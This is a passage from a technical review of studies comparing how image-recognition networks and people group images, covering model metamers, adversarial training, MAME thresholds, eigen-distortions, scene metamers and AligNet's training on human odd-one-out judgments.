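Other researchers had inverted late layers of standard networks and obtained images with recognisable content, which seems to contradict these results. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, a paper they later revised, trace the disagreement to the loss. They call their stimuli "identically represented inputs", which are model metamers in the terms used here, and write the loss in a more general form:

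L(x) = ‖g(xₜ) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(xₜ)‖ + λR(x)

Here xₜ is the original image, x the image under construction and g the network up to the chosen layer. The regulariser R penalises some property of the image other than a poor match, and λ weights that penalty. Feather and colleagues' main experiments use no regulariser (R = 0). Many visualisation studies use what Nanda and colleagues call a human-leaning regulariser, which penalises fine-grained noise and so makes the result smoother and more like a photograph.

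Nanda and colleagues added an adversarial regulariser that instead rewards images for looking different from the original. To measure how different two images look, they used LPIPS, which is built from the early layers of a network and tuned on human similarity judgments. They defined a network's "alignment" as the share of its synthetic images that LPIPS placed closer to the original than to the starting noise. The table gives this percentage for the second-to-last layer. CIFAR-10 is a set of very small photographs in ten categories.

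| Network and training data | Training | No regulariser | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Standard | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Adversarial | 51 | 46 | 14 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 63 | 79 | 0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0 | 41 | 1 |

A VGG16 with fixed parameters scores 0 or 41 depending on the regulariser. Nanda and colleagues conclude that a human-leaning regulariser overestimates the match with people, while an adversarial one makes almost every network look equally bad. They recommend comparing networks without a regulariser.

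Another reason to distrust the human-leaning version is that the original photograph always belongs to its own equivalence class, so every class contains at least one image that people recognise. A search that favours natural-looking images may find a similar one, however many unrecognisable images the class also contains. Even so, Feather and colleagues found that although a smoothness regulariser made a standard AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, it helped less than adversarial training did.

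The adversarial results need some caution too. Nanda and colleagues used LPIPS both to guide the search and to score the outcome, so a low score could partly reflect images that exploit weaknesses in LPIPS. They surveyed people only about images made without a regulariser. In the examples they print, though, the synthetic image looks nothing like the original.

The surveys also show that LPIPS is a rough substitute for human judgment. When three online workers judged whether each synthetic image looked more like the original or the starting noise, they chose the original for 99.5% of the images from the adversarially trained ResNet50, whereas the original was closer by LPIPS for about 54%. For the standard ResNet50, the figures were 5.3% and 0.4%. LPIPS clearly separates the two kinds of training, but its absolute values are a poor guide to what people see.

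Differences between the tasks explain at least part of the apparent conflict between a score of 99.5% and Feather and colleagues' finding that late-stage metamers of adversarially trained networks are not fully recognisable. Judging whether an image looks more like a particular photograph or like noise is much easier than naming the object in it after a brief look, without having seen the photograph.

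### Which training choices matter

Nanda and colleagues then used images made without a regulariser to compare ways of building and training a network. Adversarial training made the largest difference, and two variants with different losses improved on standard training by similar amounts.

The results also depended on architecture. On CIFAR-10, workers matched 96% of the images from an adversarially trained ResNet18 to the original but only 39% of those from VGG16, although the two networks had similar accuracy under adversarial attack (51% and 48%). This is further evidence that a robust model does not always have recognisable metamers. Nanda and colleagues attribute ResNet18's advantage to its residual connections, which VGG16 lacks. In their ImageNet survey, however, VGG16 scored 95.5% and ResNet18 93%, so VGG16's disadvantage may depend on the data.

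Ordinary augmentation, which flips, rotates or recolours the training images, greatly helped some adversarially trained networks and never hurt. It did not help standard networks, even in a stronger form. Combining adversarial perturbations with a self-supervised method called SimCLR gave the best results. For much of training, this combination scored higher than the best network trained adversarially with labels. Self-supervised training without adversarial perturbations had not solved the problem in Feather and colleagues' experiments, so the perturbations seem to be essential.

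However, the adversarially trained ResNet50 labelled 63% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the standard one. A designer who wants a network's groupings to be more like people's may therefore have to accept more errors on ordinary photographs.

### Matching several networks at once

If most surplus groupings are specific to a single network, an image that matches a photograph in several networks at once should be easier to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tests this prediction. Its method searches for images that every network in a set groups with the photograph, which is the intersection of the networks' equivalence classes. It takes ten steps of gradient descent on one network before moving to the next, and cycles through the set repeatedly.

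The experiments used sets of three or four networks and matched them at 20%, 50% and 80% of their depth. About 25 other networks then labelled the resulting metamers. On average, they gave the intended label to 48% of early-stage metamers, 55% of middle-stage and 42% of late-stage. Late-stage metamers in previous experiments had usually scored below 20%.

The improvement depended on architecture. It appeared for sets of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, both with and without adversarial training. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate all the patches to one another, did worse. Standard transformers produced metamers that looked unnatural and that other networks could not label. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks still often labelled them incorrectly. The evaluation relied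 on other networks and nine measures of image quality, although only people could settle whether those images show a recognisable object. The paper's description of the convolutional metamers as more "human-like" was also not tested on people, but the earlier correlation between networks and people makes it plausible.

A good ensemble metamer is also a metamer of each network in the set. The images that a standard ResNet50 cannot tell apart therefore include recognisable ones as well as the noise-like ones that a search on ResNet50 alone finds, so ensemble metamers do not show that any network in the set groups images as people do. The ensemble identifies the part of the grouping that the networks share. That could help someone who wants to know what the task requires, but it doesn't help predict how one particular network behaves.

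### Searching for the most different image

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) changed the search in another way in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*. Metamer synthesis makes an image match a photograph at one stage of the model and leaves everything else unconstrained. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, searches for the image that differs most from a reference at a chosen stage ("stretch") while a unit at a later stage, such as the output for "cup", responds as it did to the reference ("squeeze").

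A separate generator network turns lists of 4,096 numbers into images. In each round, the program produces 50 candidates, scores them on both goals, and bases the next round on the best 30%. One candidate counts as better than another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. The method needs only the unit's responses, not gradients, so experimenters could in principle use it on neurons in a living brain.

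Tausani and colleagues applied it to a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet50. Stretching the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a late layer changed pose or the number of objects. They showed the images to 25 people for 50 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among 12 categories. At every depth, people recognised images from the adversarially trained network more often than images from the standard one. But the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise as the stretched layer got deeper, while the standard network's images were easiest to recognise when the search stretched a late layer.

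Metamers of standard networks show the opposite trend. To compare the two methods, Tausani and colleagues also made metamers of the same photographs and had other networks label both sets of images. The table shows the percentage of images that six standard networks labelled correctly. Guessing would give about 8%.

| Layer | Metamers, standard ResNet50 | Stretch-and-Squeeze, standard ResNet50 | Metamers, adversarially trained | Stretch-and-Squeeze, adversarially trained |
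|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100 | 40 | 100 | 84 |
| Middle | 94 | 48 | 100 | 72 |
| Late | 31 | 78 | 99 | 72 |

At the late layer of the standard network, Stretch-and-Squeeze produced images that were much easier to recognise than those from metamer synthesis. Six adversarially trained judges gave the same result, with 64% for Stretch-and-Squeeze and 12% for metamer synthesis. In all other comparisons, including those for the other network, the metamers were easier to recognise.

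The Stretch-and-Squeeze results don't show that the standard network's late-layer invariances are more human than the metamers suggested. The method holds only one unit's response roughly constant, whereas a metamer has to match the activations of a whole stage. An image that keeps the "cup" response but changes hundreds of other activations would therefore count as an invariance under Stretch-and-Squeeze but not as a metamer. The generator had also learned from naturalistic images, so it acts much like a human-leaning regulariser. Tausani and colleagues note that it seems to push the search strongly towards natural images.

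Tausani and colleagues' late-layer metamers of the standard network may also have been poor matches. At that layer, their average distance from the original photographs was 357, while two photographs of the same category were 385 apart. For the adversarially trained network, the corresponding figures were 8 and 239. The standard network's metamers are therefore an exception to the paper's general description of metamers as far closer to their references than natural images of the same category are. An image that does not match the photograph's activations is outside its equivalence class, so people's failure to recognise the image is not evidence about that class. This makes the 31% weaker evidence than Feather and colleagues' results, in which the activations correlated almost perfectly and the small remaining differences in match did not predict recognition.

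The newest model designs in these experiments date from around 2022. In Feather and colleagues' work, people judged metamers from CLIP and one large vision transformer. People have also judged Stretch-and-Squeeze images from ResNet50. The 2025 papers extend the methods to newer convolutional networks and more transformers, but use other networks, not people, as judges. None of the experiments includes the large multimodal models that now answer questions about images, so it remains unclear here how those models group images.

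### Are unrecognisable metamers typical?

The equivalence class of a late stage is very large. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, while the second-to-last stage of ResNet50 has 2,048 activations. Around any image there are therefore at least 148,480 independent directions in which a very small step leaves those activations almost unchanged. A few hundred metamers are a tiny sample of such a class, and gradient descent from noise does not sample it evenly. The metamers may be unrepresentative, and most images in the class may look the same to people too.

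Feather and colleagues reply that uneven sampling cannot explain away the mismatch, since one unrecognisable metamer is enough to establish it. They also did nothing to make metamers look strange. Ordinary metamer synthesis only optimises for a match, whereas the adversarial regulariser and Stretch-and-Squeeze are designed to search for extreme cases. Changing the starting noise or the optimisation settings still gave metamers that people could not recognise. The same procedure gives much more recognisable images when the network has had adversarial training, so it does not inevitably produce noise.

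Feather and colleagues concede that sampling could distort comparisons between networks. Two networks might have equally inhuman classes, but gradient descent might reach the inhuman parts more easily in one of them. They know of no reason to think this happens, but they see no way to rule it out. The claim that a standard network has surplus groupings is therefore safer than any ranking of networks by how many they have.

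Whether the metamers are typical also depends on which images one counts. Almost all possible images look like noise, so noise-like images probably make up most of a late-stage class too. They are extremely rare among the photographs that a network is likely to receive, and metamers don't help much to predict how it will handle those photographs. Feather and colleagues compared metamer recognition with accuracy on unusual but natural inputs, such as line drawings, silhouettes and photographs with added snow or blur. Networks with more recognisable metamers were no better at handling these images. The correlations on two benchmarks were −0.16 and −0.17, neither significant.

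When a model groups together inputs that people can tell apart, the mismatch matters more if an application searches through possible inputs. Feather and colleagues give signal enhancement as one example. A program could clean up a noisy recording by adjusting it until a network's activations resemble those for clean speech, which is nearly the same procedure as metamer synthesis. If the network puts clean speech and noise in the same class, the program can reach its target without making the words any easier to understand.

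## Measuring directly what people cannot tell apart

A metamer experiment tests people only on images that the model cannot tell apart from a reference image. Suppose people confuse a photograph with images P and Q, while the model confuses it with Q and R. Metamer synthesis may produce Q, which people also confuse with the photograph, or R, which they can tell apart from it, but it will never produce P. To find images like P, an experimenter has to search with human judgments.

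Kamao and colleagues motivate their method, Multidimensional Adaptive Metamer Exploration (MAME), with a similar argument. They note that metamer synthesis could reveal the whole class of images that people cannot tell apart only if the model already matched human perception. In MAME, a network still supplies the directions in which an image changes, but participants' answers determine how much it changes.

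### How MAME changes an image

The network is an adversarially trained ResNet50. Kamao and colleagues use its first stage (conv1), a later one (layer3) and the pooled stage just before the labels (avgpool). Each stage has many filters, which detect patterns such as a vertical edge. If F_ik is the activation of filter i at position k, the stage's Gram matrix has the entries

G_ij = Σₖ F_ik F_jk

Suppose two filters have the activations (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1) at three positions. Their shared entry in the Gram matrix is 1 × 0 + 0 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 2, and their entries with themselves are 5 and 10. Shuffling the positions in the same way for both filters changes none of these numbers, so the matrix records which features occur together but not where, much like the summary statistics in models of texture. At avgpool, the network has already averaged over positions, so only one position is left. The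 Gram matrix there contains the products of pairs of activations, and computing it loses no further information.

The avgpool matrix has about four million entries, too many to explore one by one. Kamao and colleagues reduced each stage to a few axes with independent component analysis, a method for finding directions whose values across images are as statistically independent as possible. They ran it on 1,000 photographs, extracted 100 components per stage and kept the three that explained the most variance. The analysis scales each component to a standard deviation of 1 across the photographs.

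To make a test image, a program calculates the component values y of a reference photograph and adds an amount t to one of them:

y_target = y + t·e

Here e is 1 for the chosen component and 0 for the others. Gradient descent then adjusts the pixels until the image's values match the target. It starts from the photograph, whereas metamer synthesis usually starts from noise. In a check on 100 images per direction, the average remaining error was between 0.4% and 1.4% of the initial error. The program has to finish in two or three seconds, because the participant's last answer determines the next image.

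### The task and the staircase

Eight people did an ABX task. On each trial, they said whether a third image matched the reference or the altered version. They looked at a central point while the images appeared 4°, 8° or 12° to one side for 200 milliseconds each. Each image was 4° wide, about the width of two thumbs at arm's length. An eye tracker identified trials on which participants looked away, and the program ignored those trials when choosing the next image.

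A staircase procedure set t, the size of the alteration. Two correct answers in a row lowered t by one step, and one error raised it by one step. The steps were 10 units at conv1, 0.3 at layer3 and 0.02 at avgpool, so a participant who answered two conv1 trials correctly at t = 60 would next see t = 50. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the chance of two in a row is p². The staircase settles where moves down and up are equally likely, at p² = 0.5, which gives p = 0.707 and hence the 70.7% criterion.

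Participants did 25 trials in each of 54 conditions, or 1,350 in all. To keep them from memorising individual photographs, Kamao and colleagues drew the references from a pool of 614. The pool contained every photograph, out of 50,000, that was among the 20% closest to the average at all three stages. Each threshold therefore describes a typical member of a set of fairly average photographs, and the boundary around any one photograph could be quite different.

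### What the 54 conditions measured

The experiment explored nine axes, three components at each of three stages. It tested both directions along each axis at three distances from the centre of gaze, which makes 54 conditions. At each distance it located 18 points on the human boundary, two per axis. The first version of the paper described the result as a measurement of more than fifty dimensions of human metameric space, but the two directions along an axis are one dimension, and showing the same image further from the centre of gaze does not add another.

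These points show little of the boundary's shape between the axes. If the boundary were an ellipsoid centred on the reference, describing it in nine dimensions would take 45 numbers (n(n + 1)/2 for n dimensions), and thresholds along the axes would supply only nine. The other 36 describe how the ellipsoid tilts, which determines whether two alterations that are invisible separately become visible together.

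The table gives the average thresholds, with the standard deviation across participants in brackets. Each figure combines three components and two directions.

| Stage | 4° from centre of gaze | 8° | 12° |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 47.9 (8.8) | 63.0 (11.9) | 63.8 (8.5) |
| layer3 | 0.49 (0.13) | 0.60 (0.07) | 0.64 (0.05) |
| avgpool | 0.154 (0.018) | 0.153 (0.025) | 0.169 (0.020) |

Each of these thresholds is the average of the last five points at which the staircase changed direction. For the main analysis in the later version, Kamao and colleagues instead fitted a curve to all the answers and got similar results. From 4° to 12°, thresholds rose by about a third at conv1 and layer3 but by only 10% at avgpool.

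### Do higher thresholds mean weaker alignment?

Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches people less well at its first stage than at its last. Any step along an axis, however small, changes the network's activations, so the boundary of the network's own class lies right next to the reference. The two systems nearly agree if the human boundary is also close, but the farther away it is, the wider the range of changes that the network registers and people miss.

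This test finds distinctions that the network makes but people do not. It cannot find images that the network treats as the same but people can tell apart, because every axis follows something the network responds to. That explains why the result seems to contradict the metamer experiments, in which people recognised early-stage metamers best. An early stage keeps nearly everything in the image, so it rarely groups together images that people can tell apart, but for the same reason it makes many distinctions that people cannot see.

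However, the comparison between stages depends on their units. If the conv1 unit were 1,000 times larger, the threshold of 47.9 would become 0.048, and conv1 would look like the best-aligned stage. Scaling every component to a standard deviation of 1 gives the units a common meaning, but Kamao and colleagues say that this only partly removes the differences in scale. On this scale, a conv1 threshold of 48 would be 48 standard deviations of the variation among ordinary photographs, and it is hard to say what alteration at another stage would be comparable.

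For this reason they also measured the physical changes to the images. They subtracted the reference from the altered image at threshold and calculated the root-mean-square contrast of the difference (the standard deviation of its pixel values). This contrast was highest for conv1, so people missed larger physical changes when these followed the conv1 axes. Stage also strongly affected three other measures of image difference: SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and the network-based LPIPS and DISTS. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size on all three measures was above 0.93 for stage and below 0.37 for distance from the centre of gaze.

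These checks make it unlikely that the units alone produced the result, but the kind of change may still matter. Kamao and colleagues point out that the conv1 filters are only 7 × 7 pixels and do not capture coarse patterns. An image 224 pixels wide that covers 4° has 56 pixels per degree, so the finest stripes it can show repeat 28 times per degree. People cannot resolve stripes this fine at 8° or 12° from the centre of gaze. The experiment did not test central vision, so part of the mismatch could be specific to peripheral vision. However, conv1 thresholds hardly rose between 8° and 12°, although people's ability to see fine detail declines over that range.

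The three chosen components also explain different shares of the variance at different stages, so they may represent some stages better than others. All the directions came from a single adversarially trained network. When Kamao and colleagues applied the same alterations through a standard ResNet50 and one trained on stylised photographs, alterations at the higher stages did not clearly change the image. They did not test those images on people. If people could not see the changes, a standard network would have high thresholds at its last stage too, and the improvement with depth might disappear. The finding is therefore limited to nine axes of this network's Gram matrices, and does not yet show that early stages of networks generally match people worse than late ones.

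### Choosing a few informative changes

Measuring human thresholds for every way an image can change would take too many trials. Zhou, Chun and colleagues, in *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions*, estimate that mapping thresholds around one image of 100 × 100 pixels would require around 10,000 × 30 = 300,000 thresholds, even if people were sensitive to only 30 independent directions of change. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours per person. Colour is much easier to map because it has so few dimensions, yet in the 1940s the physicist David MacAdam needed 25,000 trials per observer to measure thresholds in a two-dimensional colour space. Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Characterization of Human Color Discrimination Thresholds Using Adaptive Sampling*, reduce the number of trials needed by choosing them adaptively and fitting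 a Wishart process, a statistical model in which threshold ellipses vary smoothly from one colour to the next.

For whole images, researchers can instead calculate which changes would be most informative about a given model and test people only on those. A model f has a Jacobian J, a table of how much each activation changes when each pixel changes slightly. The sensitivity of the model to a small change ε is

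d(ε) = √(εᵀMε), where M = JᵀJ

If every activation has independent Gaussian noise of the same size, the metric tensor M equals the model's Fisher information, which measures how well an ideal observer could detect small changes from the noisy responses.

For example, suppose a stage takes two pixel values and outputs their sum and a quarter of their difference. Raising both pixels by 0.71 changes the outputs by (1.41, 0), while raising one and lowering the other by 0.71 changes them by (0, 0.35). The two changes to the pixels are equally large, but the stage is four times as sensitive to the first. If human vision worked like this stage, the second change would have to be four times as large as the first for people to notice it.

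These two directions are the eigenvectors of M with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, λ_max and λ_min. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) call them eigen-distortions and treat them as the model's predictions of the most and least visible changes to an image. The predicted threshold for the least visible change is √(λ_max/λ_min) times the threshold for the most visible one. The least visible eigen-distortion is a local counterpart of a metamer, because the model hardly responds to it, and the most visible one resembles an adversarial perturbation.

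Berardino and colleagues showed observers a photograph and a distorted copy for one second each and asked which looked more distorted. They used six photographs, with 120 trials per distortion, and defined the threshold as the strength at which observers were right 75% of the time. To score a model, they divided the threshold for the distortion it predicted to be least visible by the threshold for the one it predicted to be most visible, then averaged the natural logarithm of this ratio. If the first threshold is 20 times the second, the score is about 3. If the model's predictions are unrelated to human vision, the score is about 0.

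In a test with ten observers, early layers of VGG16, a standard object classifier, predicted human sensitivity to distortions better than deeper layers did. People easily saw the distortions that the deep layers predicted would be most visible, but they generally also easily saw the ones predicted to be least visible. These changes barely affected the deep layers, yet people noticed them, which is a small-scale version of the mismatch that makes late-stage metamers unrecognisable.

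This is the opposite of the trend that Kamao and colleagues found, but the experiments differ in several ways. VGG16 had standard training, which tends to create surplus groupings in late stages, while the MAME network had adversarial training. MAME also measures only whether people miss changes that the network responds to, while the eigen-distortion score also gets worse when people see changes that the network does not respond to. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that the question of which stage of a network is most human has no single answer.

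### Models that tie on ordinary tests

Berardino and colleagues then trained several models on a database of people's ratings of distorted photographs. Three of them predicted ratings for new images almost equally well. A generic four-layer network with 436,908 parameters reached a correlation of 0.86, and a reweighted VGG16 reached 0.84. The third model reached 0.82 with only 12 parameters. It imitated the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eyes and the visual cortex.

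In a test of eigen-distortions with 19 observers, the 12-parameter model predicted human sensitivity much better than the others, and the generic network did somewhat worse even than early layers of the original VGG16, which had not been trained on ratings. Berardino and colleagues attribute the small model's success to its biological structure, especially gain control, which divides each response by the nearby brightness or contrast. Simplified versions with some gain control also beat the generic network. Six photographs are a small sample, but the result is a reason for caution about inferring matching classes from matching answers, because the three models agreed with people about equally well on a large set of ready-made distortions and still differed greatly on distortions made to expose their errors.

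Two models may also share the same extreme eigen-distortions but differ in other directions. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for the directions on which two models disagree most, by maximising the ratio of one model's predicted threshold to the other's, and then the inverse ratio. A participant sees the reference image and both altered versions and says which change is more noticeable. One answer is enough to favour one model for that image, though that model may still be a poor model of human vision.

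They tried this on two small networks trained to reproduce images of handwritten digits, one with a penalty that favours sparse weights and the other with a penalty that favours small weights. The networks had similar reconstruction errors. Two participants judged 200 digits, and their answers favoured the sparse network for 78% and 80% of them.

Zhou and colleagues also applied the method to MacAdam's colour data, comparing two models with the same three cone types but different noise. In one, the noise in each cone grew with its response, and in the other it was constant. The first model predicted the wrong orientation for the threshold ellipses of some greens and yellows, and the second did so for some purples and reds. This pattern of mismatches helped to locate a fault inside the models, and a model with both kinds of noise fitted better than either.

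### Comparing many models with two distortions

Comparing models in pairs soon becomes laborious, since ten models make 45 pairs and need 90 distortions. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, extend the method so that two distortions serve any number of models. For distortions u and v, model n has the log sensitivity ratio

rₙ = log(dₙ(u) / dₙ(v))

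The principal distortions are the u and v for which these ratios vary most across the models, that is, the pair that maximises Σₙ(rₙ − r̄)², where r̄ is the average ratio. If one model is four times as sensitive to u as to v, a second is equally sensitive to both, and a third is a quarter as sensitive to u as to v, then with base-2 logarithms their ratios are 2, 0 and −2, and the sum is 8. If all three are four times as sensitive to u as to v, the sum is 0. Testing people on that pair might show that all three models are wrong, but it could not show which is best. If each test with people eliminates half the models, four tests, each with a new pair of distortions, reduce 16 models to one.

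Feather and colleagues calculated principal distortions for AlexNet and ResNet50 around 100 photographs and found that AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured, high-contrast regions, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth ones. Training on stylised photographs did not change this pattern. When they included adversarially trained versions, the distortions separated the networks by training rather than architecture. Standard networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth shifts of colour and shading around edges.

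No one has yet properly tested principal distortions with human participants, so it is still unknown how people compare with the models. The 2024 paper compares models of early vision with human sight only by inspecting the distorted images. Its predictions are strictly valid only for infinitesimal changes, but people start to notice changes only at some distance from the original image, where a model's sensitivity may be different. MAME measures at that distance but uses the same few axes for every photograph. Kamao and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, partly because human sensitivity to low-level features may depend more on the image than sensitivity to high-level features does.

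### What people retain of a scene

All these experiments test what people can see when they compare images within a second or two. In *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) instead test what people retain after looking around a scene. They call a generated image a scene metamer if a participant judges it to be the same as a scene viewed earlier. This definition is looser than requiring the images to be indistinguishable, since the participant might see the difference at once if the two were side by side.

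MetamerGen builds on Stable Diffusion, a program that generates photorealistic images. It receives two kinds of description of the original scene, both produced by a separate network, DINOv2. One describes in detail each small patch where the viewer's gaze rested. The other describes the whole scene at a quarter of its resolution, as a stand-in for peripheral vision. MetamerGen has to generate the missing details of everything the viewer did not look at directly.

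In the main experiment, 45 participants each completed 300 trials. On each trial, they looked freely at a photograph until their gaze had rested on 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 places. The photograph then disappeared for five seconds while MetamerGen generated a new version from those places. Participants saw either the new version or the original for 200 milliseconds and answered "same" or "different". The photographs contained no people, clocks or printed text, which Stable Diffusion renders badly.

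Participants answered "same" for 29.4% of the images generated from their own gaze. Another 12 participants saw images generated from randomly chosen places and answered "same" for 27.7%, which is not significantly different. Using a viewer's own gaze therefore made little difference to the overall rate, although the images were meant to capture that viewer's understanding of the scene.

A further experiment with ten people compared images generated from the blurred scene, the detailed patches, or both. With both sources, 54.5% of the images passed as the same, compared with 45.8% with only the blurred scene and 8.4% with only the detailed patches. Overall layout evidently mattered far more than a few accurate details.

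Raina and colleagues think the figure for the same system rose from 29.4% to 54.5% because the images made from patches alone were so obviously different that participants became more willing to call the others "same". In a same/different task, the set of scene metamers depends partly on what else the experimenter shows, which makes it a poor fixed target for a model to match. An ABX task avoids this problem because one of the two answers is always correct, so a general readiness to say "same" cannot affect the result.

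Raina and colleagues compared each generated image with its original on a range of features to find out what made people judge the two to be the same. The clearest predictor of a "same" answer was DreamSim, a measure of overall similarity tuned on human judgments. Participants also answered "same" more often when the apparent depth of the scene matched, when the two images divided into similar regions, and when the generated image had stronger texture than the original. Pixel-by-pixel similarity did not predict their answers. Greater similarity of meaning, as measured by CLIP, was associated with more "same" answers only for images based on the viewer's own gaze, not for those based on random places.

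A regression with eight of these features explained only 3.9% of the variance in the answers. No set of features could explain all the variance, because single yes-or-no answers are noisy, but most of what determines whether a scene passes is still unknown. The paper's appendix lists DreamSim's contribution as 10%, which is probably a misprint because it is more than the whole regression explains. The next largest contribution, from vertical texture, was 0.6%.

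## Training models on human similarity judgments

Researchers can also train a network on human judgments so that its similarities agree with people's. In most of this work, people judge how alike things are, not whether two images look the same. This difference affects how such training can change a network's equivalence classes.

### The odd-one-out task

A participant sees three images and picks the one that differs most from the other two. Someone who picks the teapot from a dog, a cat and a teapot evidently finds the dog and the cat more alike than either is to the teapot. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) applies the same test to neural networks and defines a network's odd-one-out accuracy as the share of triplets on which it picks the same image as people do. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 33.3%.

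To find a network's odd one out, researchers take the representations x_i, x_j and x_k of the three images at one stage. The similarity of two images is the dot product S_ij = x_i · x_j, which multiplies matching activations and adds up the results. The image left out of the most similar pair is the odd one out. For training, a softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities. The probability that images a and b are the most similar pair is

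p(a, b) = exp(S_ab/τ) / [exp(S_ij/τ) + exp(S_ik/τ) + exp(S_jk/τ)]

where the temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the largest similarity. Suppose τ = 1 and the similarities are 2 for dog and cat, 1 for dog and teapot, and 0 for cat and teapot. The teapot is then the odd one out with probability 0.67, the cat with 0.24 and the dog with 0.09. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the answers that people gave.

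Adding the same amount to all three pairwise similarities leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the task measures only whether one pair of images is more alike than another, not whether two images look the same.

### From human choices to AligNet

The largest project of this kind is described in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). They started from THINGS, a public dataset with 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 photographs of objects. These photographs form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the answers cover less than half a percent of them. Each category has only one photograph, so THINGS contains no direct evidence about how people compare two dogs.

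Their method first fits a "teacher" to these answers. The teacher is a large version of SigLIP, a network that learned by matching images to captions. Its own parameters stay fixed, and training only finds a matrix W and a vector b that transform its 1,152 activations:

x′ = Wx + b

A penalty keeps W close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which would scale every distance equally. This is meant to preserve each image's nearest neighbours, which the original network already captured fairly well. Muttenthaler and colleagues also wanted the teacher to reproduce people's uncertainty. A single answer does not show how divided people would be, so they used a statistical model of the THINGS answers to estimate the probability of each choice, and fitted W and b to those estimates. The teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Because people disagree with each other, the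 highest achievable accuracy is an estimated 66.7%.

The teacher then labelled a much larger dataset, AligNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters according to the teacher's representations. They drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, they recorded the teacher's three probabilities instead of collecting human judgments.

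Finally, they fine-tuned several "student" networks to give the same probabilities as the teacher, a step they call soft alignment. This changes parameters throughout the student, though a penalty discourages them from moving far from their original values. The students were all vision transformers, but some had learned from labels, some from captions and some from images alone.

### Agreement at three levels

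To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a dataset called Levels from 473 participants. Its coarse triplets show images from three different categories, its fine triplets show three images from the same category, and its class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a network scores a point when its answer matches the most common human answer.

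The supplement to the preprint by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) includes two controls. In one, the student keeps its original parameters and gets only a linear map fitted to THINGS, as the teacher did. In the other, the student learns from a teacher that was never fitted to human judgments. The table gives accuracy in percent for three students. ViT-B learned from ImageNet labels, DINOv2 from images alone, and SigLIP from images with captions.

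| Triplets (human reliability) | Student | Original | Linear map only | Unaligned teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse (61.9) | ViT-B | 36.1 | 41.0 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| | DINOv2 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 49.4 | 68.6 |
| | SigLIP | 46.9 | 68.2 | 51.7 | 68.5 |
| Fine (65.9) | ViT-B | 46.0 | 42.7 | 57.0 | 60.0 |
| | DINOv2 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 55.3 | 62.2 |
| | SigLIP | 53.4 | 57.7 | 57.4 | 60.9 |
| Class boundary (89.2) | ViT-B | 88.7 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 94.0 |
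| | DINOv2 | 89.7 | 90.1 | 88.5 | 93.5 |
| | SigLIP | 82.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 93.8 |

AligNet helped most on coarse triplets, where ViT-B had started barely above chance. Accuracy on fine triplets improved less, and DINOv1, an older self-supervised network, stayed at 62.9%. ViT-B gained 20 of its 32 points on coarse triplets from the unaligned teacher, so human judgments don't explain all of the improvement. The same teacher made DINOv2 worse, so the human data seem to account for all of DINOv2's gain.

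On coarse and class-boundary triplets, the fine-tuned networks scored above human reliability, but the two figures measure different things. Human reliability is how often one person agrees with the majority of the other four, while a network's score is how often it agrees with the majority of all five. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the networks match human judgments better than people do. Suppose each person independently gives the popular answer 70% of the time and one particular alternative 30% of the time. One person would agree with the majority of the other four 61% of the time, if ties are broken at random, while a network that always gave the popular answer would agree with the majority of five 84% of the time. Human reliability is thus not an upper limit on a network's score, and 68% on coarse triplets may leave plenty of room for improvement.

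After fine-tuning, the networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. People answer more slowly when a triplet is hard, and the networks' probabilities tended to be more even on the triplets that took people longer. In the supplement, the correlation is close to 0.4 for coarse triplets and 0.5 for class-boundary ones. The *Nature* text gives the higher figure for coarse triplets, which looks like a mix-up.

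Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two multimodal models of the time on Levels, asking them in words to pick the odd one out. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 61.3% of coarse triplets, 61.3% of fine ones and 89.9% of class-boundary ones. It did better than most of the original vision networks, but scored well below the fine-tuned ones on coarse triplets.

### Generalisation and robustness

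Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether the new representations are useful by freezing each network and training a linear classifier on its activations. With one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On pet photographs, DINOv2's accuracy rose 2.7-fold. Accuracy also rose for every network on the BREEDS benchmarks, where a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles.

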